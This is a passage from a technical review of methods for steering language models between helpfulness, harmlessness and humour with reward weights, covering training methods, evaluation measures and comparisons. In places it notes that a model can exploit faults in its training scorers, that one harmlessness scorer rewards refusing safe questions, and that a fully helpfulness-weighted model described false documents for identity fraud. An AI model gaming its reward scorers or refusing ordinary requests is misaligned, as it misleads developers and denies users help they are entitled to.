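Yang and colleagues tested humour with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, 2,000 HH-RLHF prompts and the three shared scorers, and found that the offline stage was sufficient. On humour and helpfulness, the model reached a better Pareto front than merged experts or separate models trained for five weightings. When harmlessness was added, its scores at equal weights were more balanced than those of the other methods, and its front across 13 weightings was better than that of merged experts. All these results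 were measured with the same scorers that labelled the training data. Since the humour scorer gives higher scores to short, casual replies, the model may have learned to vary its length and tone more than its jokes.

The next table describes the model's replies to one prompt at three weightings. In the prompt, a person who has said they want a job as a bank teller under a fake identity asks what to do next.

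| Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.0 | Lists false documents to obtain and suggests opening an account in the false name |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Explains how to apply for a job with proof of identity, experience and qualifications |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | Asks what a fake identity is |

The weights clearly change the reply, but the reply weighted most towards harmlessness is poor because it neither refuses nor explains the risk. The model can only imitate what counts as harmless under its data and scorers, and evasive replies did under both.

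In this study, supervised training for harmlessness and helpfulness took 153 GPU hours (54 for the offline stage and the rest for two online rounds), compared with 623 for two experts and 1,477 for five separate models. The saving depends on the set-up, however. Lee and colleagues, using different hardware, found that Rewards-in-Context took slightly longer than training two experts.

The method failed when two scorers mostly agreed. Yang and colleagues found no clear front with a pair of general quality scorers whose correlation was 0.60. They suggest that the model learned the correlation and relied mainly on one of the two scores. Few training examples score high on one such component and low on the other, which is another reason to remove near-duplicate components before training.

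### Weights in the prompt

Putting the weights directly in the prompt avoids having to convert them to target scores. Directional Preference Alignment (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. Gupta and colleagues describe its training as alternating between using several reward models to select good replies and fine-tuning on those replies. According to Lee and colleagues, a later method, MOC (He and colleagues, 2026), represents the weights with special tokens.

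Gupta and colleagues call their method multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of replies without a reinforcement learning algorithm.

1. The developer draws a set of weights, rounds them to one decimal place and writes them before the prompt.
2. The model writes two replies.
3. The reward models score both replies without seeing the weights.
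4. The reply with the higher w·r becomes the preferred one, y⁺, and the other becomes y⁻.
5. The model's parameters change to reduce the loss below, where x′ is the prompt with its weights.

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x′) / π_ref(y⁺ | x′)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x′) / π_ref(y⁻ | x′)] )

Suppose one reply scores 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, and another scores 1.0 and 1.5. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the totals are 1.55 and 1.15, so the first reply is preferred. With the weights reversed, the totals are 0.95 and 1.35, so the second is preferred. The model can fit both labels only if it uses the weights. If one reply is better on both components, the label is the same whatever the weights, so the pair doesn't help the model learn to use them.

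The loss depends only on which reply has the higher total, so a reply that wins by 0.01 counts as much as one that wins by 2. Noise in the scorers can therefore decide many of the labels.

On two small versions of PaLM 2, Gupta and colleagues found that MO-ODPO had a better Pareto front than Rewards-in-Context, merged experts trained with reinforcement learning, and a single model trained with reinforcement learning on weights in the prompt. Merged experts trained with online DPO reached higher scores on each individual component and covered a wider range, but their trade-offs between components were worse. In comparisons of 1,000 responses judged by a larger language model, MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 percent higher than those of each alternative. These comparisons covered only weightings of 0.8 and 0.2, so they provide little evidence about the middle of the range.

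Gupta and colleagues also used the fake-identity prompt. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, their model's response advised against the plan and listed its risks. With a harmlessness weight of 0.8, the response was a refusal that mentioned fines and prison. Both responses are better than one that asks what a fake identity is, although the base models also differed.

Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the wide front. They trained adapters on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 for four epochs, or passes through the data, and the model behaved much the same at every weighting. They attribute this to the base model's replies not differing enough on the two components for the weights to change the labels. But in their own measurements, the harmlessness and helpfulness scorers disagree about roughly three pairs in four. If this also holds for two replies to the same prompt, most labels did depend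 on the weights. The training also differed, since Gupta and colleagues changed all the model's parameters instead of training adapters. Even in their experiments, the front was narrow after one epoch and widened later, so a single pass is not enough to rule out the method.

MAESTRO, the method of Lee and colleagues, also states the weights as percentages in the prompt, but it trains with PPO on the weighted reward, so the size of the difference in reward between replies affects training. The prompt also includes a short description of each component after the percentages. Without these descriptions, the model covered less of the range, especially at the extremes. On the question about animals to hunt for fun, the model listed animals including elk, moose and bear when helpfulness had all the weight, but omitted the reminder about licences that it gave at equal weights.

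### Weights in the parameters

In a long prompt, a line of percentages at the start may have little influence on the reply. The alternative is to apply the reward weights directly to the network.

Like merging, Conditional Language Policy (CLP), a 2024 method by Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, keeps a separate set of parameters for each component and blends them according to the user's weights. Gupta and colleagues explain that, unlike merging, CLP draws a set of weights at each training step and optimises for several components at once, so it trains the blends themselves. All components can share some parameters, which saves memory. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues also found that adding the weights to the prompt can make the model follow them better.

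Panacea, by Zhong and colleagues (2024), uses less space. A low-rank adapter can be written as a sum of simple matrices, each with a number called a singular value that sets its strength. Panacea uses the user's weights as singular values in every adapted layer. Leaving out scaling and the terms common to all users, a layer's parameters become

W(w) = W₀ + w₁u₁v₁ᵀ + ... + w_M u_M v_Mᵀ,

where W₀ is the original layer and training learns the vectors uᵢ and vᵢ. Doubling the weight on humour doubles the humour term in every layer. Training over many weightings then has to find vectors for which this simple change gives good replies throughout the simplex.

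Li and colleagues doubt that one set of parameters can be best for every weighting. Their method, Hierarchical Experts, divides the simplex into regions and has three layers.

- **Adapters.** The developer subtracts the starting parameters from those of an existing single-component expert and compresses the difference into an adapter. Merging several experts gives further adapters for weightings such as (0.5, 0.5).
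- **Routers.** A router is a very small network trained for one weighting. It decides, for each input and each layer, how much each adapter contributes. The adapters stay fixed while the routers train.
- **Preference routing.** For a new user, the system finds the nearest weightings that have an expert and blends them. Weights of (0.6, 0.4), for example, are 80 percent of (0.5, 0.5) and 20 percent of (1, 0).

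The routers train on the Chebyshev rule, which limits the worst weighted shortfall. Li and colleagues report that a plain weighted sum often pushed the model towards the ends of the Pareto front and made training unstable.

On helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, Hierarchical Experts beat merged experts and mixed probabilities, and beat Rewards-in-Context for most combinations of weights. The table shows results from a more revealing test with five components. It gives the scores for two of them, complexity and verbosity, at weights of 0.20 each and 0.33 each.

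| Method | Complexity at 0.20 | Complexity at 0.33 | Verbosity at 0.20 | Verbosity at 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Experts | 42.8 | 43.2 | 47.5 | 49.3 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 41.1 | 44.0 | 43.8 | 49.9 |

Li and colleagues compare the methods by the unweighted average of all five scores. At the second weighting, Hierarchical Experts lead Rewards-in-Context by 62.1 to 59.6. Multiplying the scores by the requested weights reduces this lead from 2.5 points to about 1.1. Rewards-in-Context changes far more when the weights change. Hierarchical Experts give better replies overall, but a user who asks them for more detail would notice less change.

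Li and colleagues describe the method as largely free of training, which is true only if someone has already trained the single-component experts. They list this dependence as a limitation.

### Which weights to train on

Methods that train on sampled weights usually draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter αᵢ for each component. If every αᵢ is 1, all points on the simplex are equally likely. Equal values below 1 favour the corners, where one component has nearly all the weight, and equal values above 1 favour the centre.

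The choice of α strongly affects how often the model trains on extreme weightings. With two components and α = (1, 1), both weights lie between 0.1 and 0.9 in 80 percent of draws. This falls to 59 percent with α = (0.5, 0.5) and rises to 99.8 percent with α = (5, 5), where the model trains on a weighting outside that range about once in 560 prompts.

Lee and colleagues tried all three settings on HH-RLHF. The centre-heavy distribution, (5, 5), worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness. It worked worst for humour and helpfulness, where the Pareto front collapsed, and the corner-heavy distribution restored it. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar reversal. On harmlessness and helpfulness, low values of α gave a model that was either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two, and the best value was 1.0. On summaries, high values gave nearly the same reply for every weighting, and the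 best value was 0.7.

One possible explanation is how strongly the components conflict. Harmlessness and helpfulness conflict so strongly that a model trained mostly on extreme weightings learns two separate behaviours, answering and refusing, and needs training on intermediate weightings to learn anything else. When the conflict is weaker, the replies that suit intermediate weightings may be much alike, so the model needs extreme weightings to learn that the weights matter. Three pairs of components are too few to establish this explanation, but a developer could use it to choose which weightings to try first in training.

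The usual objective doesn't correct a poor choice, because it maximises an average. Suppose 10 percent of the sampled weights are difficult. If a change to the model gains 0.1 on the other 90 percent and loses 0.5 on the difficult ones, the average rises by 0.04, so training favours the change. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

### Training on the weights served worst

MAESTRO changes the distribution during training. An adversary moves it towards weights for which the model earns a low weighted reward, and the model then trains on weights from the new distribution. The objective is

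max over π, min over α, of E[J_w(π)], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α).

The adversary chooses a distribution over weights rather than a single worst set. A single worst point could jump around as the model improves, and the model would not be trained on the weights around it. Lee and colleagues also keep each αᵢ between 0.001 and 100, so that the distribution cannot shrink to a point.

Training starts with every αᵢ at 1 and repeats these steps.

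1. Draw eight prompts, each with its own weights from the current distribution.
2. Let the model reply, score the replies and convert each component's scores to soft ranks within the batch.
3. Compute the weighted total Rⱼ of the ranks for each reply, and the average b of these totals.
4. For each component, compute

   gᵢ = average over j of (Rⱼ − b) · (log wⱼᵢ − ψ(αᵢ) + ψ(S)),

   where wⱼᵢ is the weight on component i in draw j, S is the sum of the αᵢ and ψ is the digamma function.
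5. Replace αᵢ with αᵢ · exp(−η · gᵢ), where η is 0.1 for two components and 0.3 for three.
6. Draw 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution and update the language model with PPO, using the raw weighted reward.

Under a Dirichlet distribution, the expected value of log wᵢ is ψ(αᵢ) − ψ(S), so the second bracket in step 4 is the amount by which log wᵢ exceeds its expected value. If replies do better than average when component i has an unusually high weight, gᵢ is positive and αᵢ falls. The model is then trained less often with high weights on that component.

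A small example with two draws instead of eight shows the size of the change. Let α = (1, 1), for which ψ(S) − ψ(αᵢ) is exactly 1. With weights of (0.8, 0.2) for humour and helpfulness, the reply has a total of 0.6. With (0.2, 0.8), it has a total of 0.4. The average is 0.5, so

g₁ = ½ · [0.1 · (log 0.8 + 1) − 0.1 · (log 0.2 + 1)] = 0.069,

and g₂ is −0.069. With η = 0.1, α becomes (0.993, 1.007), and the average weight on helpfulness rises from 0.500 to 0.503. One update barely matters, but if the same draws and totals came up 100 times in a row, α would reach (0.5, 2.0) and the average weight on helpfulness would be 0.8. One pass through the 30,000 BeaverTails prompts allows about 470 updates.

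The adversary can also move towards the centre. If the draws (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9) have totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, both g₁ and g₂ are negative, so both values of α rise and balanced weights become more common.

Lee and colleagues compared this with the three fixed distributions. The gain was modest for the pair of harmlessness and helpfulness, and much larger for the pair of humour and helpfulness, where none of the fixed distributions covered the whole range. A finer search might have found a better fixed distribution, but each candidate would have needed its own training run.

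However, a low weighted reward does not mean that the model has much left to learn. The best possible weighted reward is convex in the weights, so even a perfect model would usually earn less near the centre of the weight space than at the corners, and the adversary would keep sampling there. Lee and colleagues found much lower rewards near the centre and took this as evidence that the adversary concentrates on real conflicts. A better measure would be the gap between the model's reward and the best achievable reward for the same weights, but finding that best reward requires a separate training run for each weighting.

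The soft ranks add another approximation. Each reply's rank depends on the other draws in the batch, so the update does not exactly follow the stated objective. Lee and colleagues call it a heuristic, and the evidence for it is experimental.

A developer also has to reconsider β, the coefficient of the penalty for straying from the reference model. An expert trains on its component at full strength, while a weight-conditioned model with M components trains on each at an average weight of 1/M. If the model ignored the weights, the same β would make the penalty M times as strong relative to the reward, and the model would need a coefficient of β/M to match the expert. For an expert with β = 0.2, that is 0.1 for two components and 0.067 for three. Lee and colleagues obtained better fronts with these lower values, but they also allowed the model to move further from the reference in those runs,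 so the lower coefficient may not account for the whole gain.

### Weights proposed from the prompt

*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates the weights with a small second network that takes the prompt as input, rather than with a fixed distribution or an adversary. The system converts these weights into a vector and adds it to the language model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next-token probabilities.

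Training alternates between the two networks. The language model writes replies under the proposed weights and learns from the highest-scoring ones. The second network then adjusts its proposals to make those replies more likely, and also moves them towards reference weights computed from the reply's scores:

w̃ₖ = exp(rₖ / τ) / (exp(r₁ / τ) + ... + exp(r_M / τ)).

With τ = 1, a reply that scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for humour gives reference weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Xu and colleagues argue that a reply that misses the requested trade-off is still a valid example of a different trade-off, much as in Rewards-in-Context. But the formula compares scores from different components, so adding an arbitrary constant to the humour scores would change every reference weight.

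The design also limits what the weights can do. Because the output layer is linear, adding a vector to the final hidden state shifts a given token's logit by the same amount at every position in the reply. The weights can make casual words more likely throughout, for instance, but can't directly produce a joke at the end and plain language before it. Putting the weights in the prompt instead lets every layer use them in context.

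The main difficulty for personalisation is that the proposed weights depend on the prompt and not on the person. Two people who type the same question get the same weights, even if one of them dislikes jokes. The second network could provide default weights for a new user, and the system could replace them once it has that user's own weights.

### When to use one model, and how to change its components

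A weight-conditioned model is a good choice when the reward components are settled and many people use the service. Because the weights are in the prompt, the server runs one set of parameters for everybody, without the separate blends that merging needs or the extra computation that mixing needs. The model also trains on the compromises that most users are likely to want.

Experts are preferable when they already exist or when the list of components will keep changing. They can also be better for users at the extremes, as the merged online-DPO experts were. When the weights are given in the prompt, users can write their own, and Yang and colleagues warn that a malicious user could request harmful target scores. The application should therefore add the weights itself and ignore any in the user's text.

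The table shows what each method needs when the developer adds a component.

| Method | Where the weights act | To add a component |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | Target scores in the prompt | Score the data for it and repeat the training |
| Directional Preference Alignment, MO-ODPO, MAESTRO | Prompt | Retrain with the longer list of weights |
| CLP, Panacea | Parameters | Add parameters for it and retrain |
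| Hierarchical Experts | Choice and blend of adapters | Add an expert, then routers for the new weightings |
| Meta-Aligner | Final hidden state | Retrain both networks |

Li and colleagues say that Hierarchical Experts can take a new component without retraining the existing experts, because an old weighting such as (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.0). This keeps the old weightings working, but users who want some of all three components may still need new routers or merged adapters to get good replies.

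Lee and colleagues tested whether a model could adapt to a new component from its prompt alone. They trained it on harmlessness and helpfulness, then replaced harmlessness with humour in the instructions, and also tried the reverse. The model covered most of the range of one trained on the new pair, and four to five times the range of the untrained base model. But helpfulness was in both pairs. A model that had learned to write less when helpfulness had a low weight would get high scores from a humour scorer that rewards brevity, even if it had learned nothing about humour. A fairer test would use two components that were absent from training.

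In Lee and colleagues' experiments, one MAESTRO run took about as many GPU hours as training one expert, so retraining the model to add a third component could take roughly the same compute as training a new expert for it. Checking the result is the larger burden, because retraining can change the replies at every weighting, including weightings that worked before.

A faulty scorer is harder to replace in a weight-conditioned model than with separate experts. If a developer using separate experts finds that the harmlessness scorer rewards refusing safe questions, they can retrain only the harmlessness expert. In a weight-conditioned model, that scorer has influenced the model's behaviour at every weighting that includes harmlessness, and a new scorer with a different scale would also change what a weight of 0.3 means.

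## Testing whether the model follows the weights

A steerable model has to write good replies and change them when the weights change. To test this, the developer fixes a set of prompts and a grid of weights, generates a reply to every prompt at every weighting, and averages the scores for each component. Each weighting gives one point, and the best points form the measured front. Lee and colleagues use 11 weightings for two components and 13 for three.

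### Four measures of a front

Let J(w) be the list of average component scores when the model receives the weights w. The weighted reward at those weights is s(w) = w·J(w). Three of the usual measures summarise s(w) over the grid of weights. The average weighted reward is its mean, the score at the worst-served weights is its minimum, and the gap is its maximum minus its minimum.

The remaining measure, hypervolume, is the area the front covers above a reference point chosen to be worse than every point on the front. With three components it is a volume. Suppose a model's scores for helpfulness and humour are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), and the reference point is (0, 0). Each point covers a rectangle with opposite corners at the reference point and the point itself. Cutting the area into vertical strips avoids counting the overlaps twice. Between helpfulness 0 and 1 the tallest rectangle has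 height 3, between 1 and 2 it has height 2, and between 2 and 3 it has height 1. The hypervolume is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that works for any number of components. For three points and two components, it adds the areas of the rectangles, subtracts the overlap of each pair and adds back the overlap of all three, which gives (3 + 4 + 3) − (2 + 1 + 2) + 1 = 6. For K points it has 2^K − 1 terms, or 2,047 for eleven points, so using strips is easier when there are two components.

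The next table compares this model with three others at weights of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) on helpfulness and humour.

| Model | Points | Hypervolume | Average | Worst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weights | (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) | 6.00 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Ignores them | (2, 2) every time | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Reverses them | (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) | 6.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
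| Ignores them but writes better | (2.7, 2.7) every time | 7.29 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 0.00 |

The model that ignores the weights has a perfect gap and the same worst score as the model that follows them. Reversing the weights gives the same hypervolume as following them, because hypervolume does not depend on which weights produced which point. Mukherjee and colleagues use hypervolume to train a varied set of models when the users' weights are unknown. The last model is best on all four measures, but a user who wants only humour would get 2.7 from it and 3 from the model that follows the weights.

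A developer can isolate the effect of the weights by calculating

G = average of w·J(w) − w̄·J̄,

where w̄ is the average of the weights in the grid and J̄ is the average of the points. The second term is the average weighted reward to expect after shuffling the points at random among the weightings. G is 0.67 for the model that follows the weights, −0.67 for the one that reverses them and 0 for the two that ignore them. It is also the sum, over the components, of the covariance between a component's weight and its score, so adding a constant to a component's scores does not change it.

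The worst score and the gap do depend on constants added to the scores. Adding 1 to every humour score does not change the replies but raises the first model's gap from 1 to 1.5. Hypervolume depends on the reference point, which Lee and colleagues place slightly below the lowest score any method reached on each component, so adding one very poor method would change every hypervolume. Units also differ between scorers. Merged experts have a hypervolume of 8.79 for harmlessness and helpfulness in Lee and colleagues' comparison and 68.54 in that of Xie, Ban and colleagues, so these numbers are only meaningful within one study.

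### The October 2026 comparison

Lee and colleagues compared five methods for serving many weightings, all on Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups merge experts, while Rewards-in-Context, Panacea and their own MAESTRO each train one model that takes the weights or target scores as an input. The table shows averages over five random seeds on BeaverTails. The best score is the weighted reward at the weights where a method does best, and it equals the worst score plus the gap. The GPU hours are for training on harmlessness and helpfulness.

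| Method | Harmless–helpful: hypervolume | Worst | Best | Humour–helpful: hypervolume | Worst | Best | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 2.33 | 5.54 | 0.35 | 2.35 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 2.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 | 2.49 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 2.19 | 4.55 | −0.05 | 2.26 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 1.56 | 4.46 | 0.20 | 1.54 | 20.37 |
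| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 1.92 | 8.87 | 1.08 | 2.19 | 8.95 |

MAESTRO has the highest hypervolume and the highest worst score on both pairs. It beats Bone Soups in hypervolume by 1.1 and 1.9, much more than the standard deviation between seeds, which is below 0.4 for both methods. It also has the highest average weighted reward, at 1.32 for harmlessness and helpfulness and 1.51 for humour and helpfulness, compared with 1.12 and 1.23 for Bone Soups.

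On the best-served weights, MAESTRO scores lower than both kinds of merged expert and Rewards-in-Context, so its small gap comes partly from doing less well where the other methods do best. Those weights are probably near the extremes, where the best possible weighted reward tends to be higher. A user who cares almost only about humour might be better off with merged experts, while MAESTRO is the better choice for someone who wants a compromise. Panacea's gap on harmlessness and helpfulness is 1.25, almost as small as MAESTRO's 1.16, but its average weighted reward is the lowest of the five methods.

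On summaries of Reddit posts, where the two scorers hardly conflict, the best method depends on the measure. MAESTRO and Bone Soups have nearly equal hypervolume (1.48 and 1.47), Bone Soups has the highest worst score, and Rewards-in-Context has the smallest gap. Panacea has the highest average weighted reward but the lowest hypervolume and the lowest worst score.

For HH-RLHF, Lee and colleagues plot the fronts and describe MAESTRO's as outermost for both pairs. They also call Bone Soups comparable on humour and helpfulness. This claim is unlikely to be about BeaverTails, because the hypervolumes in the table don't support it there. They suggest that MAESTRO's lead is larger on BeaverTails because training teaches the model to keep following the weights even with that dataset's longer prompts.

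Training a separate model for each of the eleven weightings took 101.94 GPU hours, more than eleven times as long as MAESTRO. Lee and colleagues say that MAESTRO matches or exceeds these separate models, but the five-seed results don't include the separate models, so the evidence for this claim is weaker than for the rest. The other methods took about twice as long as MAESTRO because they train two experts or need extra stages or passes through the data.

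The main limitation is that Lee and colleagues were testing their own method. They had to write their own version of Panacea, and they left out the Bone Soups step that moves the merged parameters further from the starting model, because the released code tunes that step on data that overlap with the training set. They did try three learning rates for MAESTRO and Bone Soups, and MAESTRO had the better front at each. The base model dates from 2023, replies were at most 128 tokens long, and the assistant scorers have less than a billion parameters each. Five seeds are enough to rule out luck as the reason for the ranking, but it might not hold with a current model or better scorers.

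### Rescoring with held-out scorers

All the scores in the table come from the scorers used in training, so a method could do well by exploiting their faults. To test for this, the developer scores the same replies again with reward models not used in training, then compares the fronts. This takes little compute because the replies already exist.

Lee and colleagues did this for harmlessness and helpfulness. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, while the front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues attribute this to Rewards-in-Context learning to reproduce target values from particular scorers, which makes it depend on them most. This is plausible but incomplete, since the reinforcement learning methods maximised scores from the same scorers. Rewards-in-Context also already had the lowest hypervolume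 for this pair before the rescoring.

The HH-RLHF result is harder to interpret than the BeaverTails result because the training scorer for harmlessness rewards refusals of safe questions. When most of the weight was on harmlessness, both held-out scores fell for every method.

Held-out scorers have their own scales, so the difference between a gain of 2.0 on the training scorer and 0.5 on a held-out one may mean nothing. The developer can make gains comparable by expressing each in standard deviations of the reference model's scores on that scorer. Suppose raising the humour weight from 0 to 1 increases humour by 1.5 standard deviations on the training scorer and 0.3 on the held-out one. If both scorers measure humour about equally well, most of the gain is specific to the training scorer. The developer can also use measures that need no scorer, such as reply length. If average length falls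 from 120 words to 30 as the humour weight rises, the developer should check whether the shorter replies contain any jokes.

### Judgement by people

A large language model can act as a judge that does not share the small scorers' training. Gupta and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Ultra, showing it each pair of replies in both orders and counting a verdict only if it was the same both times. A method won a prompt only if it was better on either helpfulness or harmlessness and at least tied on the other, so it could not win by sacrificing one for the other.

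The preferences of a judge like GPT-4 may not match those of users. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers disagreed about whether Jang and colleagues' merged experts beat their single model, so a developer who relied on GPT-4 would have chosen the system that people liked less.

A human test should measure whether the model follows the weights separately from the general quality of its replies. The developer generates two replies to the same prompt, with humour weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and asks people which is funnier without showing them the weights. If the weights have no effect, people will pick the 0.8 reply about half the time. With one judgement on each of 100 prompts, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a result of 60 percent is two standard errors above chance. The developer also asks which reply is better for someone who wants mostly humour, because a model could be funnier at 0.8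 and still give such poor answers that nobody would choose that setting.

### Prompting as a baseline

Reward mixing is worth doing only if it works better than asking an ordinary model for the same trade-off. Lee and colleagues gave the same instructions and percentages to their base model, without their training, and its replies barely changed. That is a weak baseline, because it was an old seven-billion-parameter model with only some supervised training. Jang and colleagues' crowdworkers also preferred replies from merged experts to replies from a model with the preferences written in its prompt, but this comparison again used a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023.

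Newer models are better at following instructions, though not always precisely. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 to rewrite texts. They used fixed formulas to score reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length from 0 to 1. Their main test had 64 texts with 32 goals each, such as making the text slightly more formal and much shorter.

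The evaluation separates two kinds of error. Miscalibration is the error in the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Side effects are the movement at right angles to that direction, divided by the total movement. Suppose a user asks for reading difficulty to rise from 0.4 to 0.8 with formality staying at 0.4, and the new text scores 0.6 on both. Miscalibration is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, because the text moved only half as far as requested. The side-effect score is 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.71, because formality changed as much as difficulty did.

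In the main test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had the lowest median side-effect score of any model, at 0.718, which means that even this model typically changed the text about as much in unrequested ways as in requested ones. Larger models came closer to the requested size of change, with miscalibration falling from 0.667 in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion-parameter version, but they still had large side effects. Llama 3.3 missed the target by more when asked for harder but less formal text (a median distance of 0.535) than when asked for harder and more formal text (0.404). More detailed prompts brought the size of the change closer to the request but did not remove the side effects.

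Chang and colleagues then tried two remedies that use the measurements. First, they generated four rewrites with the small Llama 3.1 and kept the one closest to the target. This gave a median distance of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1. Second, in a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, they trained the small model by reinforcement learning to reduce this distance. The average distance fell from 0.300 to 0.119, while the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model reached 0.210.

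This training mostly improved the size of the changes. The average side-effect score worsened slightly, rising from 0.147 to 0.160, although the untrained model scored low partly because it copied the text unchanged in 13 percent of cases. Chang and colleagues also report that training closed the gap in side effects between requests to move both qualities in the same direction and requests to move them in opposite directions. The gap closed because the score for same-direction requests got worse (0.216 to 0.322), while the score for opposite-direction requests hardly changed (0.330 to 0.317).

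Prompting does better when the aim is simply to make a quality appear. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. Most of the methods change the model's internal activity while it writes, but the comparison also included prompts, adapters and full fine-tuning. None of the methods that change internal activity made the model express the requested concept more strongly than the better prompt did without also causing more side effects overall. The table shows results for the smaller model in English, where a judge scored each quality from 0 to 2.

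| Method | Gain in requested concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Trained adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR, which changes internal activity | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Neither study tested numerical weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, so the evidence is indirect. It suggests that a good prompt may be enough for a few broad settings such as "more humorous", and that training on measured scores can help when the exact amount of a quality matters. Models released since 2025 may follow prompts more precisely than those Chang and colleagues tested.

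A developer should therefore run the comparison on the model they intend to use. The prompt should describe each component and turn the weights into clear instructions, perhaps with examples, because a bare "80% humorous" is a poor test of what prompting can do. A stronger baseline samples four replies to that prompt and returns the one with the highest w·r. This uses the same scorers as reward mixing and needs no training, but the model must write four replies for every request. Training is worthwhile only if the trained model clearly beats both baselines on held-out scorers and with human judges.

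### Checking each setting

The model can behave badly at one weighting even when its average result across weightings is good. Gupta and colleagues warn that weights can guide the outcome without guaranteeing it, so the developer should check the results at each weighting as well as the average.

One check is whether a component's score rises steadily with its weight. Theory gives a precise version. Let J and P be the scores and penalty of the best model for weights w, and J′ and P′ those of the best model for w′. Each model is at least as good as the other for its own weights:

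w·J − P ≥ w·J′ − P′ and w′·J′ − P′ ≥ w′·J − P.

Adding the two and cancelling the penalties gives

(w − w′)·(J − J′) ≥ 0.

With two components, the humour score minus the helpfulness score should never fall as the humour weight rises. A clear fall means training has not found the best replies for one of the weightings. The developer should use the same prompts at every weighting and calculate the standard error from the differences within each prompt, since some prompts produce higher scores than others. It also helps to look for weightings that score worse than another weighting on both components, because a user would get better replies from the other one.

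Equal steps in weight should also produce changes of similar size. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) reports results for a method that changes a model's internal activity, using steering strengths between −30 and 30. It divides the effect by perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is and rises when the writing breaks down. The adjusted effect was nearly linear in steering strength, and later experiments used only the range in which quality held up. A developer with a reward-trained model can likewise plot the scores across the whole range of weights and remove settings where the writing deteriorates.

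If equal steps in weight produce uneven steps in the score, the developer can adjust the slider without retraining the model. Suppose humour scores are 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0 at weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Interpolation gives an expected score of 0.5 at a weight of about 0.61, so the slider should send that weight when it is at its midpoint. The slider then shows the expected amount of humour in the reply rather than the weight on humour. If the system has inferred a user's weights from their choices, it should send those weights unchanged.

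The last check is whether the model keeps its factual accuracy and general ability at extreme weights. Yang, Jiang and colleagues provide an example of how to test this. They measure knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, language understanding, instruction following and resistance to harmful requests at several steering strengths, then subtract each result from that of the unsteered model. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the intended effect and tended to be larger in languages other than English. With the smaller Gemma model, relevance fell more in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish than in English for 11 of 13 methods, including prompting, where the loss rose from 0.11 to 0.20.

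The developer can run the same tests on a weighted model with equal weights and with all the weight on each component in turn. Multiple-choice tests are not enough, because a model with all its weight on humour could choose the right option and still invent a fact for a joke. The developer should also ask factual questions in ordinary conversation and have someone check the answers. If accuracy falls at one extreme, the simplest remedy is to limit the slider's range so that it can't reach that extreme.

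## Finding a user's weights

Once a model follows the weights, the developer needs to know which weights to send for each user. The user can state them, or the system can infer them from the user's choices between replies.

### Why stated weights are hard to interpret

A humour weight sets how much a point of humour counts relative to the other components, not what share of the reply will be jokes. If humour has 60 percent and helpfulness has the other 40 percent, one point of humour counts as much as 1.5 points of helpfulness. The size of a point depends on the scorer. If the developer switches to a humour scorer whose scores vary half as much, a setting of 60 percent gives the balance that 43 percent gave before, because 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.43. The penalty for straying from the reference model also changes the result. Users can't see these details, so they can only try a setting, read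 some replies and adjust it.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) says that preferences can be hard to put into words, which makes it difficult for users to specify weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) says that people often cannot fully explain why they prefer one option to another. Both papers assume this difficulty and do not test how well people set weights.

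Ratings can also reveal almost nothing about how much of one quality a user would give up to get more of another. PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and various language models, includes participants' ratings of how much they cared about eight qualities, on a scale up to 100. Shenfeld and colleagues reproduce one participant's ratings: 100 for six qualities, including safety, factuality and helpfulness, 72 for creativity and 0 for values. Dividing each rating by the total gives six weights of 15 percent, one of 11 percent and one of zero.

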